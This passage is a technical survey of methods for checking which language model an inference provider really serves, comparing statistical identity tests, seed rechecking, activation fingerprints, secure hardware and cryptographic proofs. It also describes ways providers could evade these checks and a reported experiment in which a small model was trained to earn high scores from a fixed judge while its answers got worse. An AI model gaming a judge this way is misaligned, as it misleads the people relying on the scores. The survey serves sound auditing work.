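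Later experiments by Cai and colleagues were less favourable. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. For larger models, detection fell to roughly the 5% false-alarm rate when 20% of answers came from the 8-bit copy. The experiments also showed that differences in serving software could produce large distances for an honest provider. A provider could also recognise the test, because few customers send the same prompt ten times.

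### Ranking one answer among a hundred

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take ordinary questions from real ChatGPT conversations and send each one to the service only once. The checker then generates 100 answers to each question with its own copy of the claimed model.

The checker scores each answer by how unusual its wording is. At each token, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the checker records the rank of the one in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The checker then finds the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

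If the service runs the claimed model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute that tends to choose less likely words will produce too many values near 1. The checker repeats the procedure for $n = 100$ prompts, labels the shares $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$ from smallest to largest, and computes

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

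The sum compares the sorted shares with evenly spaced values, so a large $W$ is evidence that the answers came from a different distribution.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit copies, it averaged 64% for Llama 3.2 3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 63%, 50% and 21% for model equality testing with the same number of queries. Detecting a 4-bit copy of a different Llama model with Kaplan's quality ratings would take about 720 queries. The ratings could not detect a 4-bit copy of Qwen, because it scored as well as the original.

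The test largely failed on 8-bit copies. Its average power was 13% for Llama and 5% for the other two models, and 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate. It was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that weaken a model's safeguards, with average power of at least 86%. A quality score might miss such a prompt if the model still answered ordinary questions well.

On live services, the test flagged Llama from Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of trials. It was also less sensitive than model equality testing to harmless formatting differences. Model equality testing always flagged Hugging Face's Mistral because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, and its flag rate fell to 21% when Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

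The checker pays the service little, but has to generate 10,000 reference answers and needs the model's weights to rank the tokens. An outsider therefore cannot use this test on a closed model. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knows the method and sends the genuine model any prompt likely to reveal the substitution.

### Budgeting for dilution

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* by Zhang and colleagues, instead prompts the model for random numbers or strings, such as a short sequence of digits. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on strings from known models checks for answers that the claimed model would rarely give, which Zhang and colleagues call tells.

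Suppose a provider substitutes on a fraction $\rho$ of queries, and a fraction $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells. Each query then produces a tell with probability at least $\rho q$, so the chance of seeing none in $m$ queries is at most $e^{-\rho q m}$. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below $\delta$, the checker needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho\, q}$$

queries, rounded up. If the provider substitutes on one query in ten, half of the substitute's strings are tells, and the checker accepts a 5% chance of missing it, $m$ is 60. Detecting GPT-6.2 Sol in one answer out of ten by quality would take almost 120,000 answers.

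The difference arises because making substitution ten times rarer multiplies the number of queries needed by about a hundred for a quality average, but by ten for tells. The tenfold growth holds only if the claimed model almost never produces a tell itself. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over 60 queries, it can produce one at most about once in 1,200 answers. If the two models' strings overlap too much for that, the number again grows about a hundredfold.

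In a diagnostic test on commercial models, the median number of queries needed was roughly 64 at 5% dilution, 32 at 10% and 16 at 20%. The version meant for real audits uses a more conservative test, which had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% with 80 queries and 30% dilution. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of claimed and substitute models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 pairs because the models were too hard to tell apart, in some cases since they were closely related.

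IRIS can also estimate $\rho$ and identify the substitute if given samples from that model. But a provider could recognise requests for random strings and send them to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

Checkers can also test agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, by looking at which tools they choose. *AgentProv* (2026) records a service's choices in a set of standard situations and measures the squared distance between them and the claimed model's choices, the same calculation as in the example with answers A and B. For image models, checkers can use prompts designed to make one model draw something different from the rest.

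### Comparing providers with one another

A network may have many nodes that all claim to run the same model but no trusted copy to check them against. Gaia, one such network, compares the nodes with each other. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) propose that approved validators send the same question to every node and turn each answer into an embedding vector. A node whose answers lie far from the others' is flagged as an outlier and can then be suspended or lose part of its deposit.

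Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B by asking 20 factual questions 25 times each. They report that the distances between the models' average answers were 32 to 65 times larger than the scatter among a single model's answers.

These ratios overstate the gap between models because the distance adds up the differences across all 1,536 numbers in the vector, while the scatter is an average per number. Measured the same way, the distances are only about 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter. The averages still separate the models, because two batches of 25 answers from one model would differ by about 0.07 by chance, while even the two Gemma models differed by 0.16.

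The correction matters more for Gaia's second experiment, which compared two nodes running the same model, one with reference documents about Paris and the other with documents about London. The average distance was 0.086, but chance alone would produce about 0.08 given the reported scatter, so the experiment gives little evidence that the method can tell the two sets of documents apart.

The method also assumes that most nodes are honest. If most nodes switch to the same cheaper model, the honest ones become the outliers. Yuan and colleagues did not test quantised copies, which would probably be much closer to the original than another company's model.

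### Rechecking an answer with the same random seed

Identity tests need many answers largely because the model chooses its words at random. If the provider and the checker share the seed that determines these random choices, the checker can predict almost every token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called Token-DiFR.

Serving software commonly gives each possible token $i$ a value

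$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's own score for the token, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is random noise generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest value. The checker feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy, adds the same noise and finds the token $\hat{t}$ that should have come out. If the provider delivered $t^*$, the checker records the gap $z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$, which is zero when the two match. More than 98% of tokens matched for honest providers.

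Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of one long answer. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler check, which averages how likely the answer's tokens are, on a 4-bit copy whose temperature they had adjusted to match the original's average. The simpler check did barely better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

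Different hardware remains a problem. When honest providers of Qwen3-30B-A3B used different GPUs, the normal variation between them hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The checker also needs the model's weights, though it can check an answer faster than a provider can write it, because a model reads a finished text in parallel, often at three to five times the throughput of writing one.

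### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A provider can reveal more by sending a compressed record of the values inside the model as it runs. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker recomputes the values and compares them. It reports detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models does not work for small changes such as quantisation. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit copies from as few as two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

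These fingerprints show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could produce an answer by any method, run it through the claimed model and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would then have no reason to cheat, because it would still have to pay to run the claimed model.

That argument seems too strong, given their own figures for reading and writing. If reading an answer with the large model costs a quarter as much as writing it, and a small model can write it for a tenth as much, the provider pays 35% of the honest cost and still passes. Token-DiFR would catch this because the small model's words would not match the seed, so a network that uses fingerprints should also check the seed.

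### Rerunning disputed answers

A network can also use optimistic verification, accepting every answer by default and letting others challenge it. If a challenger reruns the query and gets a different result, a referee settles the dispute, for instance with Gensyn's Verde. This adds little overhead when nobody objects, but payment may not be final until the challenge period ends, which typically takes seven days, according to Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*.

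The network depends on at least one honest party holding the model, rerunning the answer and objecting in time. It also needs repeated runs to match exactly. In an experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and still gave 80 different answers. The differences came from rounding, which depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

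This obstacle may be shrinking. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports predicting the exact results of runs on four types of Nvidia graphics processor using ordinary serving software. If the method works on busy commercial servers, a challenger would not need the same hardware as the provider.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. The hardware measures the program loaded there and signs a statement with a key from the manufacturer. If the statement covers the query and the answer, the customer can check that an approved program produced that answer.

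This has the lowest overhead of any strong evidence available. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without the protection. It reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with one request at a time.

The customer now has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection. This matters in a PoQ network, where strangers keep the machines in their own homes and offices. The signed measurement must also cover the model's weights, since an approved program could otherwise load a cheaper model.

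Yuan and colleagues object that a server could run the right model in the protected area and answer customers with a different one. Signing each query and answer inside the protected area prevents this. With suitable settings, the hardware can also keep the provider from reading the hospital's notes, which no test of the answers could show.

### A rival proposal from a PoQ developer

DGrid AI has published several papers that develop PoQ, but in December 2025 its researchers also published the most direct attack on it. Chan and colleagues argue that PoQ leaves networks open to model downgrades. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to get high scores from a fixed DeBERTa judge, then compared it with the 70-billion-parameter version on 1,000 queries.

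| Model | Judge's score | Human rating | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | $0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.65 | $0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the judge | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.52 | $0.10 |

The training raised the small model's score almost to the large model's but made its answers worse. The paper does not describe the human raters, however. The judge is also an entailment model, a type whose scores had already correlated negatively with F1 in DGrid AI's tests, so a better judge might be harder to exploit.

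Chan and colleagues call the two top scores statistically indistinguishable. If the ± figures are standard deviations, this is wrong, because about 20 answers would be enough to detect a gap of 0.02. Even then, the payment problem would remain, since the provider would cut its costs by almost 90% and lose about 2% of its score.

Chan and colleagues' alternative combines three kinds of evidence. Secure hardware signs every answer, anyone can challenge an answer by rerunning it, and about 1% of cases require a cryptographic proof. In their simulation, the system cost $0.07 per query and had an average delay of 0.8 seconds.

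These figures appear to leave out most of the cost of the proofs. The paper puts the cost of verifying one proof at $45 and the time to generate one at more than 1,200 seconds. If 1% of queries require a proof, that adds an average of 45 cents and more than 12 seconds per query. The network could demand proofs less often, but it would then catch fewer cheats.

### Cryptographic proofs after 2025

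A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation without repeating it. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. After each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed model computed that answer from the customer's query. If the cryptography is sound, producing a false proof that passes is practically impossible. The customer only has to check that the commitment belongs to the right model. For an open model, anyone can do this by recomputing the commitment from its weights.

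One of the main arguments for PoQ was that these proofs were slow to produce. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues cited a time of 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That figure is now badly out of date.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one graphics card. The proof cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens, and took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. If Chan and colleagues' network used such proofs for 1% of its answers, generating them would add less than a tenth of a cent per query. At 135 megabytes, however, a proof is far too large to check cheaply on a blockchain.

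The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary rounding would make exact checking impossible. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on school arithmetic and on a broad knowledge test. The customer therefore gets proof that a slightly altered copy ran. The proofs also reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

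*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies proofs with the same argument that critics of PoQ make, that judging a model from its output is unreliable even when the output is good. FlashProve, the provable inference prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the model's weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model.

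FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a provider can cut an answer short and still pass. A follow-up for commercial services, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), has a computer-checked security theorem that depends on an explicit list of cryptographic assumptions.

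Faster proofs check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every internal value, then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes. But a single check can miss an error outside that path, so the customer gets a weaker guarantee.

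### Using quality scores and identity checks together

Even if the hospital has proof of which model ran, it still needs a quality check, because the right model can write a dangerous summary.

Having both results also makes each easier to interpret. If a provider passes an identity test but scores badly, the likely causes are wrong settings or reduced reasoning, as with the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash. If it fails the identity test but scores normally, it may be using different software or an undisclosed quantised copy. IRIS could distinguish almost every pair of hosts serving the same model, so a network should ask for an explanation before it fines anyone. Failing both tests is more suspicious, and the network could withhold payment until the provider supplies stronger evidence.

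The checks that take little compute can run all the time. A network could score every answer with a small model, since PQML's scorers take milliseconds, and mix 100 ordinary-looking identity queries into each week's traffic. To catch dilution, it could recheck random answers with a shared seed. As with regenerated images, if the provider substituted one answer in ten, 30 random checks would very likely include at least one substitute. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, an honest provider would have a 26% chance of at least one flag in those 30 checks, so a flag should lead to a larger sample or a cryptographic proof.

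Outside checkers have fewer options for closed models because they do not have the weights. They can still buy answers from the developer and use model equality testing or IRIS, but anything stronger requires the developer's help.

| Method | What it establishes | Access needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | The answers score as well as expected | Queries and answers | Milliseconds per answer with a small scorer | Many models can earn the same score |
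| Model equality testing | Whether the text differs from the claimed model's | Sample answers from the claimed model | About 250 answers, under $1 | Often misses 8-bit copies and dilution |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Whether the wording is typical of the claimed model | The model's weights | 100 queries and 10,000 reference answers | Misses most 8-bit copies |
| IRIS | Whether random strings fit the claimed model, and the share that do not | Sample strings from the claimed model and likely substitutes | Tens of queries | Providers can recognise the queries |
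| Gaia's peer comparison | Whether a node answers like its peers | Several nodes that claim the same model | 25 answers per question in the experiment | Fails if most nodes make the same swap |
| Token-DiFR | Whether the tokens match the claimed model and seed | Weights and a shared seed | One reading of the answer by the model | Hardware differences hide small changes |
| Activation fingerprints | The claimed model processed the text | Weights and changes to the provider's software | A few bytes per token, plus one reading | Another model may have written the text |
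| Optimistic verification | Nobody has successfully challenged the answer | Weights and exactly repeatable runs | Reruns by challengers and a wait of days | Fails if no honest party checks |
| Secure hardware | An approved program produced the answer | Special processors and the provider's help | About 3 to 15% lower throughput | Physical attacks, or weights left unmeasured |
| Full cryptographic proof | The committed model computed what the proof covers | A commitment to the weights and the provider's help | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Too expensive for every answer, and covers an altered copy |
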